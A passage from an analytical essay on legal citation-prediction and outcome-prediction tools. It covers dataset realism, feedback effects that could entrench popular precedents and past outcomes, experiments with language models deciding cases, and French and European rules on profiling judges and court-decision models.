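The method in the last row uses information that nobody has before the judgment, and it still finds only a third of the cited cases in the top 50. Better predictions of the legal concepts would therefore bring only limited improvement. The facts also come from finished judgments, so even the 26 percent may be too high for a pending case. The test is still more realistic than several older ones. Santosh and colleagues pointed out when they built the dataset that researchers had often used whole judgments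 as the query and hidden only the citations, which left the court's reasoning in place.

Real searches can look quite different. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) introduces a set of 170 questions, each about nine words long and matched with an average of three relevant paragraphs from appeal briefs. It classes both LePaRD and the veterans' data as having no real queries and no hand-checked targets. A program that does well with 300 words of a judge's prose may do much worse with a nine-word question.

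### What a correct citation prediction shows

Bărbulescu relied on *Copland*, while the government tried to distinguish it. A program that predicted "*Copland*" for both sides' submissions would be right twice without having identified either argument. Other citations add little, as when a judge cites a fifth case for a rule that nobody disputes. The scores above count all these citations equally, so they measure whether a program can find a relevant case but not whether it can identify what the case is cited to show.

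The text before a citation also helps predict it, because writers often paraphrase a case's rule before naming the case. In the veterans' study, RoBERTa's first suggestion was right 79 percent of the time when the citation came within 16 tokens of the text it had received, but only 42 percent at a distance of 113 to 128 tokens. Huang and colleagues take the gradual decline as a sign that the model also learned longer patterns in the argument. That seems reasonable, though reused standard text could produce some of the same effect.

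Kim and colleagues print a more extreme example. The query contains only a citation to a trademark case, a note that this case is quoting another one, and an opening quotation mark. The program has to supply the words that follow. The writer had already found the precedent, so the remaining job was to recall its best-known sentence. One example does not show how often this happens, but a simple check would be to remove queries that name the source.

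Whether such clues count as leakage depends on the user. A tool can properly use a sentence that a clerk has already written and wants an authority for, but a lawyer who doesn't yet know which rule applies has no such sentence to enter.

The scoring can also be too strict. LePaRD accepts one sentence as correct for each quotation, although several precedents may state the same rule. A licensed attorney who checked 100 LePaRD examples found that in 99 of them the context was enough to see why the quoted sentence was relevant, but was not asked whether another sentence would have done as well. Huang and colleagues examined 200 errors and found that in 16 percent of them the Board cited the suggested authority slightly later. Counting these later citations as correct would raise the share of correct first suggestions from about 66 to 71 percent. In about 5 percent of the errors, the program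 suggested a regulation instead of the statute behind it, or the reverse.

Lawyers would have to read the remaining "errors" to find out how many are useful suggestions. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that the Strasbourg court may cite selectively or leave out relevant precedents, but they did not commission an expert review because it would be expensive. *LegalPincite* (2026), a dataset of paragraphs from EU court judgments, builds on 110,601 pairs of citing and cited paragraphs and 890 relevance ratings by two legal experts. Researchers could use ratings like these to estimate how often a program's suggestions are relevant even though the court did not cite them.

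A prediction can also match a citation that the court should not have made. Huang and colleagues report that a higher court reverses or sends back about 72 percent of the Board's decisions that reach it. Only about 15 percent of single-issue decisions are appealed, and these are presumably among the weaker ones. Still, a tool trained to imitate the Board will also learn its mistakes.

### How tools could make popular cases more popular

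Suppose two precedents support a point equally well, and courts have cited the first 60 times and the second 40 times. If the next 100 writers choose in the same proportions, the first case keeps its 60 percent share. Now suppose a tool lists the first case at the top because it has more citations, and 80 of those 100 writers cite it. The totals become 140 and 60, which raises the first case's share to 70 percent. If this continues, its share will approach 80 percent, although it has not become a better precedent. The effect occurs only if writers choose the top result more often than they would have chosen that case without the tool.

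Some designs would leave cases out entirely. Huang and colleagues dropped authorities with fewer than 20 citations in the training data, and DistilBERT can return only the sentences on its list. A new precedent cannot appear until it has enough citations and the developers have retrained the program. The Dutch filter's predictions could be self-fulfilling, because a judge is less likely to cite a decision that the search page hides.

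Citations seem to attract further citations. Schepers and colleagues describe a 2019 study of more than 17,000 Strasbourg cases up to 2016, in which Leitão and colleagues attributed most of the citation pattern to outside factors and a "rich-get-richer" effect, which usually played the larger part. They also describe a 2021 study in which Mones and colleagues found that, over time, a decision's content became less useful for predicting links between decisions, while its position in the network became more useful.

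This evidence is about citation in general, not the effect of prediction tools. Popularity is hard to separate from quality, since courts would cite a clear and correct judgment even if nobody knew how many citations it already had. There are also good reasons to prefer a well-known precedent, because the other side will find it harder to dispute and courts that rely on the same cases are more likely to treat people alike.

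Tools that draw attention to popular cases are already in use. Mahari and colleagues note that legal research platforms often prominently display frequently cited passages. The Dutch judiciary's internal database gives each decision an authority score, which it updates as new citations come in. Neither fact shows that these tools have changed what judges cite, and none of the prediction studies above tested this. A court could find out by giving some clerks search results ranked by relevance alone and others results that also favour popular cases, then comparing what the two groups cite. This would not show whether predictions also entrench case outcomes.

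## Whether prediction tools would entrench existing patterns

A search tool that ranks precedents by citations can make popular cases more popular. Similarly, a tool that predicts outcomes from a court's past decisions could entrench the pattern in those decisions if judges or lawyers act on its predictions. Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that prediction tools have ample data and work as intended, and still sees cause for concern, because an accurate tool reproduces past patterns.

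### A judge who disagrees with the prediction

Some proponents want judges to consult a predictor so that their decisions become more consistent. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ask what "consistent" would mean. It could mean that every judge would decide a given case the same way. Courts could guarantee this by giving every judge the same program and ordering them to follow it. Even a poor program would then be 100 percent accurate, because its predictions would determine the decisions. Judges would also keep repeating any wrong decisions the program had learned from.

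Consistency could also mean that courts decide similar cases alike. A prediction helps with this only if the program matches cases the way judges do, and a program that works from wording may match them differently.

Now suppose that judges must consider the prediction but need not follow it. A judge thinks a tenant should win, but a program that is right 80 percent of the time predicts a win for the landlord. Bex and Prakken argue that the prediction gives the judge no reason to defer to it. The 80 percent is the program's accuracy across all its test cases, and the judge knows far more about this one. They compare it to guessing the nationality of a man called Giovanni. If 80 percent of people with Italian first names are Italian, an 80 percent chance that he is Italian is a sensible estimate until one learns that his surname is Dutch.

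The example shows that the judge can't simply adopt the figure of 80 percent. The prediction may still be useful, since Giovanni's first name is some evidence, and a judge could treat a surprising prediction as a reason to reread the file. But nobody has a good method for combining a prediction with the judge's own assessment, and Bex and Prakken fear that judges who have to consult a program will feel pressure to agree with it and think less hard about the case.

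As an exception, Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to judges always following the program if a legal system cared most about its total number of errors and research showed that judges made fewer errors this way. A bank that decides on loans can likewise reasonably rely on statistics, even if it misjudges some customers, because it cares about its total losses.

That research would have to measure how often the judge is right when a judge and a program disagree. In an invented example, they disagree in 20 of 100 cases, and a panel of experienced lawyers later decides which of them was right in each. If the judge was right in 12 of the 20, always following the program would make 12 correct decisions wrong and correct eight wrong ones, adding four errors overall. If the judge was right in only eight, it would remove four errors. The other 80 decisions would stay the same. Ordinary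 accuracy scores don't measure this effect, because they count whatever the court decided as correct.

Even with such evidence, Bex and Prakken regard whether to always follow the program as a question of legal policy. Doing so would mean ignoring the particulars of a case, which would very likely break current rules of procedure and would disadvantage people whose cases are unusual.

An explanation can help a judge where a bare prediction can't, because the judge can check it. If a program predicts that the landlord will win because the tenant agreed to the rent increase in writing in March, the judge can look for that document and disregard the prediction if there isn't one. Bex and Prakken say the judge should consider only the explanation's content and ignore the fact that a program predicted the outcome. They compare this to reading a law journal, which may be reliable in general but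 should not be copied automatically by any judge.

In 2021 Bex and Prakken ruled out programs that work from raw text because these could not give legal reasons. Language models can now give such reasons, which weakens that objection. Bex and Prakken also demanded that researchers test whether the explanations improve the decisions of real decision-makers, and that demand still stands. Dutch researchers ran such studies in the late 1980s and 1990s with civil servants who used legal software to decide benefit claims. Bex and Prakken suspect that the field has neglected these studies since then partly because accuracy scores are much easier to produce.

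### Leaning on the old rate

Suppose courts grant 40 percent of some kind of claim. Attitudes then change, and judges deciding on their own would now grant 60 percent. But a tool shows them the old rate, and they give it a weight of 90 percent:

new rate = 0.9 × old rate + 0.1 × 60%

In the first round the rate rises only to 42 percent. The developers then retrain the tool on the new decisions, and in the second round the rate rises to 43.8 percent. After n rounds, the share of the change still to come is 0.9ⁿ, so with one round a year, half of the change takes about seven years (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

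| Weight on the old rate | Rate after 1 round | After 7 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 42.0% | 50.4% | 57.6% |

The delay depends almost entirely on the weight. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the effect of AI aids on pretrial and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent". That would suggest a weight near the top of the table. But AI aids for pretrial decisions usually estimate how a defendant will behave, and judges may respond differently to a forecast of what other judges would do.

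In this example the change eventually happens, because the judges keep their own view that 60 percent is right. If they came to see the tool's figure as normal, their view would drift towards 40 percent, and part of the change would never happen.

### Yes-or-no advice

A tool that only recommends an answer can change a pattern as well as preserve it. Suppose courts have granted 60 of 100 claims that look identical to the tool. To be right as often as possible, it has to recommend "grant" for every such claim. If judges always follow it, the grant rate rises from 60% to 100%. If they follow it in half of the cases and decide the rest as before, the rate rises to 80% (50% + 30%). When the developers retrain the tool on these decisions, the record supports its advice more strongly than before.

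Whether this is harmful depends on why the courts rejected the other 40 claims. If those claimants had stricter judges, uniform decisions would be fairer, provided that granting the claims is legally right. But if they had missed a deadline that the tool's input did not mention, uniform decisions would produce 40 new mistakes. The tool is right on 60 percent of the old cases under either explanation, so a court can't tell from the tool's accuracy which one is true.

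A prediction tool can turn a disparity in past judgments into a uniform outcome. Czech courts give mothers sole custody in most cases, so a tool given only the parents' sex would recommend the mother every time.

A tool that shows "60 percent" instead of "grant" avoids turning a 60-40 split in past cases into a 100-0 split in new ones. But the judge must still either grant the divorce or deny it, and so has to find out what distinguishes the past cases in which it was granted from those in which it was denied.

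### Claims that never reach court

Lawyers who earn a fee only if they win and companies that fund lawsuits for a share of the proceeds already choose cases by their chances of success. Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* (2023) reports that at least 44 funders committed more than $3.2 billion to US lawsuits in 2022. If these lawyers and funders rely on a prediction tool, they can entrench existing patterns even if no judge uses the tool.

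If lawyers turn away claims that a prediction tool rates poorly, its underestimates can persist because the courts produce no new results to correct them. Suppose the tool has ten past examples of a new kind of claim, and the claimants won two. It rates such claims at 20 percent, but their real chance is 40 percent and the first ten claimants were unlucky. If lawyers turn away anything rated below 30 percent, the courts hear no more of these claims and the rating stays at 20 percent. If six of the first ten had won, lawyers would have brought more cases and lost more often than they expected, and the rating would have come down.

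Bad luck on this scale is fairly common. If the real chance of winning is 40 percent, ten cases produce two wins or fewer about 17 percent of the time, so about 17 out of 100 such kinds of claim would disappear. A few lawyers might be able to bring one back by ignoring the rating and bringing ten more cases. They would win four on average, which would make the record six wins in 20 and put the rating back at 30 percent.

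Alexander gives *Elisa B. v. Superior Court* (2005) as an example of a claim that a prediction tool might have kept out of court. Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa B., for twins Emily had conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. The statute referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided the question. The California Supreme Court derived a new rule from earlier cases, including one about a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son, and Elisa B. had to pay.

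Alexander expects a tool would have given this claim a very low score, mainly because machine learning was poor at reasoning by analogy. Current language models are much better at it, and one might well have suggested the winning argument. But the lawyer would also have wanted to know how likely the court was to accept it, and past outcomes offered little help with that.

Lawyers' own hunches can exclude people too. In 2014 and 2015, before such tools were common, Alexander and two colleagues found employment lawyers moving from discrimination claims to unpaid-wage claims, which are easier to prove. Some workers with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. But hunches vary from lawyer to lawyer. If ten lawyers each have a 20 percent chance of accepting an unusual claim, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is

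1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If all ten use the same tool with the same threshold, they will all accept or all refuse.

Some tools also don't account for the strength of a claimant's case. Axios quotes a vendor who says "We don't look at the law or the facts" and reports 81 percent accuracy for newly appointed judges. Two people before the same judge could receive the same rating even if one had much better evidence.

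Alexander suggests that developers give extra weight in training to unusual claims that succeeded, that law firms refuse to let a score alone decide whom they represent, and that government agencies track which cases private lawyers avoid and bring some themselves. The example with ten extra cases suggests that this last remedy could work even on a small scale, but someone would first have to notice that lawyers had stopped bringing a kind of claim. In 2023, Alexander knew of no study of how prediction tools affect lawyers' choice of clients.

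### Stagnation, contestability and judgment in advance

Alexander calls the likely result of relying too heavily on prediction "super stare decisis", after *stare decisis*, the Latin name for standing by precedent. The common law develops because people keep bringing unfamiliar facts and arguments to court. In the United States, for example, the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon developed the law of sexual harassment out of a statute against discrimination at work. If lawyers bring only the kinds of claim that have already won, judges have few chances to develop the law. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon has a related worry, that a program trained on old decisions will keep applying the attitudes of their time after society's attitudes have changed.

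Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal philosopher who led the COHUBICOL project, focuses on contestability. She argues that the law protects people partly by letting them challenge how it applies to them, and that a statistical forecast gives them no legal reasons to challenge. She has also argued that people should be able to contest the design of such systems as well as their results. Her objection is strongest where a forecast replaces a decision that someone would otherwise have had to justify. Emily B., for example, could not have appealed against a low score in a lawyer's office the way a losing party can appeal against a judgment.

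Pasquale and Cashwell describe predictive analytics as "an engine of influence", meaning that it affects the courts as well as observing them. They fear that courts might use predictions to rank applications. Those with low ratings would then wait longest, so the rulings that might prove the ratings wrong would come last. Bex and Prakken add that a forecast of who will win does not show how much work a case needs, so it does not help a court manage its workload. They are right about workload, though a human rights court might still have a good reason to hear probable violations first, especially if the applicant is in prison.

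Pasquale and Cashwell also expect richer litigants to gain most, and their advantage could skew later forecasts. Suppose 100 workers sue large employers, and 50 have claims that would win. The employers buy good forecasts and settle 40 of those 50 privately. The courts hear the other ten and the 50 weak claims, so workers win 10 of 60 cases, or 17 percent. A tool trained on those judgments would give the next worker with a strong claim a low chance of winning.

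The legal scholar Christopher Markou objects even to accurate and unbiased forecasts. Legal Theory Blog's *Markou on Judged in Advance* (2026) outlines his argument. Law is premised on people acting first and a court judging them later, with public reasons. Once lawyers use forecasts to choose cases and negotiate settlements, the forecasts become "operationally prior to judgment", and managing expectations replaces giving reasons. Markou sees this as a loss of freedom because people have less room to act before they are judged.

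Lawyers were forecasting judgments long before computers, however, and most of their clients settled without a judgment. If software makes a difference in kind, it is probably because many more disputes are settled based on a forecast, or because everyone relies on the same forecast. Better accuracy could bring that about. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court data, and it correctly predicted 82 percent of the cases in the 2024 Term. A client has more reason to settle based on a forecast that accurate than on one barely better than guessing.

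### Precedent, inconsistent judges and people without lawyers

Defenders of prediction can reply that precedent also preserves existing patterns. Courts are supposed to treat a tenant today as they treated earlier tenants in similar cases, and people rely on that when they sign a lease. But a court following a precedent applies its legal reasoning, while a predictor carries forward anything that was associated with the outcome, including the lower court's name or the country sued. A supreme court ruling can also bind every court below it the next day, but it adds only one example to a training set of 10,000 cases.

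Forecasts can even speed up change. *Predicting, Up and Down* (Avery, 2022) distinguishes predicting up, or forecasting what a later decision-maker such as a higher court will do, from predicting down, or forecasting what the person before the court will do. Its example of predicting up is *Barnette v. West Virginia State Board of Education*. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 1940 that schools could make pupils salute the flag. In 1942 a lower court anticipated that the justices were changing their minds and ruled for the pupils, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1943. A program that relied on past outcomes would probably have predicted a win for the school board.

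Avery also surveyed nearly 200 sitting US judges about legal prediction, and lists "technological-legal lock-in" among the problems that prediction raises. The survey is useful evidence of what judges think about prediction, but their opinions may be a poor guide to how seeing a forecast would affect their rulings.

Prediction can also reveal inconsistency that already exists. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* points out that being able to predict rulings from things that should be irrelevant helps to show where judges are using discretion. *The Judge Variable* applies the idea to 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live, testing whether the individual judge's habits affect the result.

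Suppose a court assigns eviction cases at random, and one judge orders eviction in 70 of 100 cases and another in 50 of 100. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The court can discuss the gap with both judges without telling either how to decide the next case. The figures don't show which judge is right, and it would be a mistake to push both towards 60. Bex and Prakken accept this use of prediction because it concerns a series of cases and leaves each decision to the judge.

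The other main reply is that prediction tools could make legal help more affordable. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor who co-founded the Canadian legal prediction company Blue J, is among those who see AI as a way to widen access to the law. *Can AI Make Justice More Just?* (Tews, 2026), an interview, discusses how AI could do this. Alarie has a commercial interest in the technology, but Alexander, who has warned about its dangers, makes a similar case. A cheap forecast can replace some of the advice people now have to buy. It could also help a law firm fill most of its caseload with safe cases and use the income to take on a risky one like Emily B.'s.

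People without lawyers could also supply the unusual cases that lawyers turn away. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33 percent to 16.94 percent after generative AI became widely available. The timing does not prove that AI caused the rise, an objection that Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes to a similar study, which found a rise from 11 to 17 percent. The new plaintiffs may also have used chatbots mainly to write their complaints rather than to forecast the outcome. If they bring novel claims but argue them badly, their losses would further lower the ratings that prediction tools give those claims.

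### Language models in the judge's role

Two experiments compare language models with judges on the same case materials. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran reused an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The materials came in four versions, which varied the precedent and the defendant's character. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. His character was not supposed to matter legally. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times, and law students had also taken part in an earlier study. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the published differences.

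| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o follows the law more closely than judges, who responded to sympathy but not to precedent. The comparison is fair, but GPT-4o did not follow precedent strictly. It still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favored overturning them, and the precedent influenced the students more. The judges' figures are also rough, since each is based on ten people or fewer. Newer models gave broadly similar results, and precedent had an effect in the expected direction in 13 of 14 further runs with various models and settings.

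Posner and Saran found it hard to change GPT-4o's approach through instructions. In the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for upholding, it still upheld the conviction every time when they told it to decide as a legal realist, but it gave policy reasons for doing so.

Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, instead of deciding the case itself. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, although the real share had ranged from 40 to 100 percent. A yes-or-no prediction based on these answers would have been "uphold" in all four versions. They suggest that GPT-4o may have been relying on the fact that appeal courts usually uphold decisions.

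In the second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, a dispute over a car accident that 61 federal judges had already decided in an earlier study. The task was to choose between Kansas law, which capped part of the damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap. Some versions used a fixed rule that pointed to the state where the accident happened, while others used a more flexible standard that favoured the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 made the legally expected choice every time, while the judges did so in 52 percent of cases. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

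Posner and Saran do not treat every departure from the expected answer as a mistake. A flexible standard gives a judge discretion, and legal realists hold that judges sometimes depart from formal law for good moral or practical reasons. Such departures may help the law develop and keep public support. If so, a court that never departed from the formal answer would lose those benefits, even though its decisions looked more correct.

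These results complicate the fear of entrenchment, because a model that applies the stated law would disrupt judicial habits such as leniency towards sympathetic defendants. A predictor trained on the judges' decisions would learn and continue those habits. But a model that applies the stated law could still entrench the legal rules themselves. The experiments didn't test whether a model would recognise a good argument for changing a rule, as the court did in *Barnette*.

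Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested the opposite risk, that a model would give way too easily to a skilful advocate. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or model settings acted as judges. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of n contests, the measure of persuadability is

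p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, p is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. Each advocate argued both sides of the cases at random, so a judge who ignored the quality of the arguments would score near zero.

Every model was persuadable to some extent. Depending on which model was judging, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of contests on average, and 63 to more than 90 percent when the best advocate faced the worst. A judge should respond to good arguments, and a model that can do so is at least open to new ones. But if a party could win nine contests out of ten by hiring the better advocate, Pasquale and Cashwell's concern about richer litigants would apply to the judge as well as to the forecast. Suttle and Lillis also found evidence that some models were hard to persuade because they couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so resistance to persuasion is not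 necessarily a good sign. The main experiment had no human judges, so we don't know whether these models are easier to sway than people.

### Judges and lawyers with access to the tools

In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than half of them used AI at work at least occasionally. According to Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 30 percent used it for legal research but only 1.8 percent, or about two judges, used it to make decisions. Judges who rely on AI for decisions may have been less willing to reply or to say so. AI used only for legal research can still influence a ruling, depending on which precedents it lists first.

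None of this evidence measures how much seeing a forecast changes a judge's ruling, or how many good claims a low rating keeps out of court. The 90 percent reliance and 30 percent threshold in the examples above are therefore illustrations, not estimates.

One field experiment tried to measure how forecasts affect real cases but couldn't, because hardly anyone used the tool. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. In interviews, some said they distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had about the case. Bex and Prakken would raise the same objection to a judge using such a tool, but a defender who wants to know what sentence to expect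 is in the same position as the gambler or the bank, and would have made more accurate predictions on average by trusting the software.

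## What legislators and courts have allowed and forbidden

The main rules on prediction tools govern whom a tool may profile and who must make the decision, but they set no minimum accuracy for forecasts.

| Rule | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe charter, 2018 | Not binding | Courts, developers and legislators, if they choose |
| French ban on profiling judges, 2019 | Law | Anyone who reuses judges' identities |
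| Chinese rules on similar cases (2020) and AI (2022) | Instructions from the Supreme People's Court | Chinese courts |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Law, applied in stages | Developers, and courts that use their systems |
| Korean Judicial AI Roadmap, 2025 | Plan | Korean courts |
| Indian court regulations, 2026 | Draft, published in June | Indian courts |

### France's ban on profiling judges

In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning expert, published an analysis of French asylum rulings showing that some judges had rejected almost every application and others very few. He also built a free website, SupraLegem, where anyone could compare judges. The academics Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen report in Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) that judges sent Benesty many e-mails, their union published critical articles, and in 2017 a government commission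 recommended changing the law.

Parliament was then deciding how to put court decisions online for free. The Senate wanted to rule out any risk of identifying a judge. The National Assembly's law committee refused, because courts would have had to delete whole passages before publishing anything. The Assembly instead kept judges' names and restricted how people could use them, through *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018).

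Article 33 of the French law of 23 March 2019 forbids reusing the identity data of judges, prosecutors and court clerks if the purpose or effect is to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their real or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. Because the ban covers effect as well as purpose, it can apply to a researcher who publishes a table of delays by judge without meaning to compare them.

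Terlier and colleagues wanted to stop people from saying that one judge is harsher than another, or sides more often with women than with men. Opposition deputies challenged the ban before the Constitutional Council, arguing that better knowledge of judges' habits would make litigants more equal. The Council rejected the challenge on 21 March 2019. It held that Parliament was entitled to prevent pressure on judges and to keep litigants from choosing a court to suit themselves. The Conseil d'Etat's *Concours interne de recrutement d'attachés d'administration de l'Etat* (2020), a recruitment exam at France's highest administrative court, reprints the ruling.

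The second danger is less convincing. In Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges "will not stop analytics"*, the Paris lawyer Philippe Glaser points out that nobody can know in advance which judges will sit, so a litigant can't choose a court for its judges. The ban also covers information about people, not courts, so a company may still publish how often each court of appeal grants a type of claim, which a litigant with a choice of courts would want to know.

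Pressure on judges is a better reason for a ban on statistics. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest judges' union, describes one judge who was confronted by another parent at her son's school over an acquittal, and another who, while on holiday, was berated by a stranger about immigration rulings. But these incidents involved individual decisions, so a ban on statistics would not have prevented them.

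### How much a judge's record reveals

The Conseil d'Etat's exam also includes a 2019 column by Jacques-Henri Stahl, who doubts that statistics can reveal much about French judges. Most French courts decide important cases in panels, deliberate in secret and publish no dissents. Stahl gives the example of the president of a chamber, whose job includes signing the orders that reject inadmissible applications.

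Some invented numbers show the problem. Two judges each reject 70 of 100 ordinary applications. One of them also presides over a chamber and signs 100 orders rejecting inadmissible ones. That judge's rejection rate is

(70 + 100) / (100 + 100) = 85%

while the other's is 70 percent, although they are equally strict.

An analyst who knows about the orders can leave them out, so this is an argument for careful statistics more than for a ban. The Verfassungsblog article calls Benesty's evidence compelling because the sample was large and the courts had distributed the cases at random. Random distribution rules out the explanation that some judges received weaker applications, but only for the cases that the courts actually distributed at random.

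If the differences were real, an asylum seeker's chances depended heavily on who heard the case, and the ban makes this harder to discover. Langford and Madsen think the ban violates freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. They accept that protecting the authority of the courts can be a legitimate aim, but consider a blanket ban with a prison sentence disproportionate. The Constitutional Council's ruling does not settle this, because the Council tests laws against the French constitution and leaves the Convention to other courts.

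They also argue that the ban extends to ordinary legal scholarship, such as attributing a doctrine to a particular judge. The wording allows that reading, but the Constitutional Council described the target as profiling through the processing of personal data, which fits a database of rulings much better than a commentary on one judgment. The ban clearly covers statistical research on named judges under either reading.

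*The Judge Variable*, a 2025 study of custody rulings by French appeal courts, replaced the judges' names with codes to work around the law. This protects the judges from publicity, which was the main concern. It is less clear whether it complies with the law, because someone has to use the names to assign the codes and the study's purpose was to compare judges.

The ban hinders commercial forecasters less than it hinders researchers who look for bias. SupraLegem's developer, writing as pommedeterresautee, recalls in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that judges' names did not improve the site's model. But in Strasbourg, a model using only judges' surnames classified 65 percent of cases correctly. The difference may be that French panels vote in secret, which makes an individual judge's habits harder for a program to detect.

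### Enforcement, and the attempt to remove the names

The union's note contains no example of a prosecution. The union complains that people can combine judgments with data from social media and spread the results "quite freely" despite the criminal offence. Judges can ask a court to remove their names from published decisions for safety or privacy reasons, but search engines may still show the earlier versions. The union therefore wants courts to remove every judge's name before publication, as it says Luxembourg does.

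A working group reached almost the same conclusion in the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), voting nearly unanimously to hide the names of judges, clerks and lawyers in the public database. Legal publishers, technology companies and researchers could get fuller versions by signing an agreement with the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, and possibly paying a fee.

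The group's draft law repeats the 2019 ban word for word and makes no exception for research. A university could therefore obtain the judges' names under such an agreement and still commit an offence by comparing the judges.

According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, Article 10 of a 2026 criminal justice bill would have hidden the names of judges and clerks both online and in the copies that courts give to outsiders. The Assembly voted to delete the article by adopting *Amendement n° 26*, proposed by K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) and dated 23 June. They argued that wealthy companies could rebuild the missing information from their own files, while citizens and independent researchers could not.

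That argument also counts against the 2019 ban, at least in part. An insurer that appears before the same court hundreds of times a year learns the judges' habits from its own cases. The injured person on the other side usually has only one case and may not lawfully buy a comparison of the judges from anyone else.

### What France left unregulated

The government commission's report of January 2018, which the Conseil d'Etat exam quotes at length, raises concerns beyond profiling. It warns that prediction tools find correlations that need not be causes, that a program can repeat serial errors or biases in past judgments, and that a change in the law can make the training cases irrelevant. It also foresees "performative effects", where forecasts could bring about the results they predict if lawyers and judges rely on them. It suggests light supervision by the state, certification by an independent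 body, or making developers disclose how their algorithms work.

According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the justice ministry cited the planned ban on profiling judges when a deputy asked about these recommendations. But the ban doesn't regulate the accuracy of tools that don't use judges' names. Article 33 doesn't stop a company from selling forecasts it has tested only on finished judgments, or a lawyer from turning away clients because of them.

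### DataJust, the state's own model

A year after the ban, the French state set out to model court decisions itself. A decree of 27 March 2020 authorised the justice ministry to develop an algorithm called DataJust from rulings on compensation for personal injury. According to a question in the Assemblée nationale, these rulings came from the ordinary and administrative courts of appeal from 2017 to 2019. The ministry wanted to evaluate policy on liability, draw up an indicative scale of awards, help parties settle, and inform judges. The authorisation was for two years only, according to slides from the ministry's civil law department, the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau (2022).

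The decree did not conflict with Article 33, because the state planned to model compensation amounts rather than the judges. The ministry told a deputy in the Assemblée nationale that it was testing whether a scale was possible for harms with no market price, such as pain.

Critics feared that a scale would freeze awards at their past level and weaken the principle that victims are compensated for their own individual loss. Supporters argued that lawyers and insurers already used unofficial scales, so an official one would at least let victims see the figures. Both points have some force, since a published scale helps a victim who would otherwise accept an insurer's first offer, but also gives the judge a figure to rely on instead of assessing the individual loss.

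The data also came only from cases that someone had appealed, whereas most injured people settle or accept the first judgment. If victims with unusual injuries appeal more often, the appeal courts' average award for a broken wrist would be too high or too low for an ordinary one, even if the algorithm had no errors.

ActuIA, a news site on AI, reports that the ministry abandoned DataJust on 13 January 2022, about ten weeks before the authorisation was due to expire. Twelve days later the deputy Hetzel (2022) asked how much DataJust had cost, and why the ministry seemed to want to keep data that the decree required it to delete. The question lapsed in June when the parliamentary term ended.

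### The Council of Europe's charter

The Council of Europe, which the Strasbourg court belongs to, had considered both kinds of tool in 2018. In December of that year, its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. The charter's five principles are respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and control by the user. Under the last principle, a judge must be able to review the decisions and data used to produce a result and remain free to depart from it.

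An appendix to the charter sorts uses by how much caution they need. It encourages better search tools for case law and accepts scales of awards in some civil disputes (the purpose of DataJust) if developers take considerable methodological precautions. It lists profiling judges and anticipating court decisions as more doubtful uses, to be considered only after further scientific study, and profiling individuals in criminal cases as the most doubtful.

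The charter is the broadest of these instruments. It deals with accuracy, bias and the independence of judges, and its call for further study was justified because the results available in 2018 came mostly from finished judgments. But it is not binding, so a developer who ignores it faces no penalty, and it contains no test that a court could use to decide whether a particular tool is accurate enough.

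### The EU AI Act

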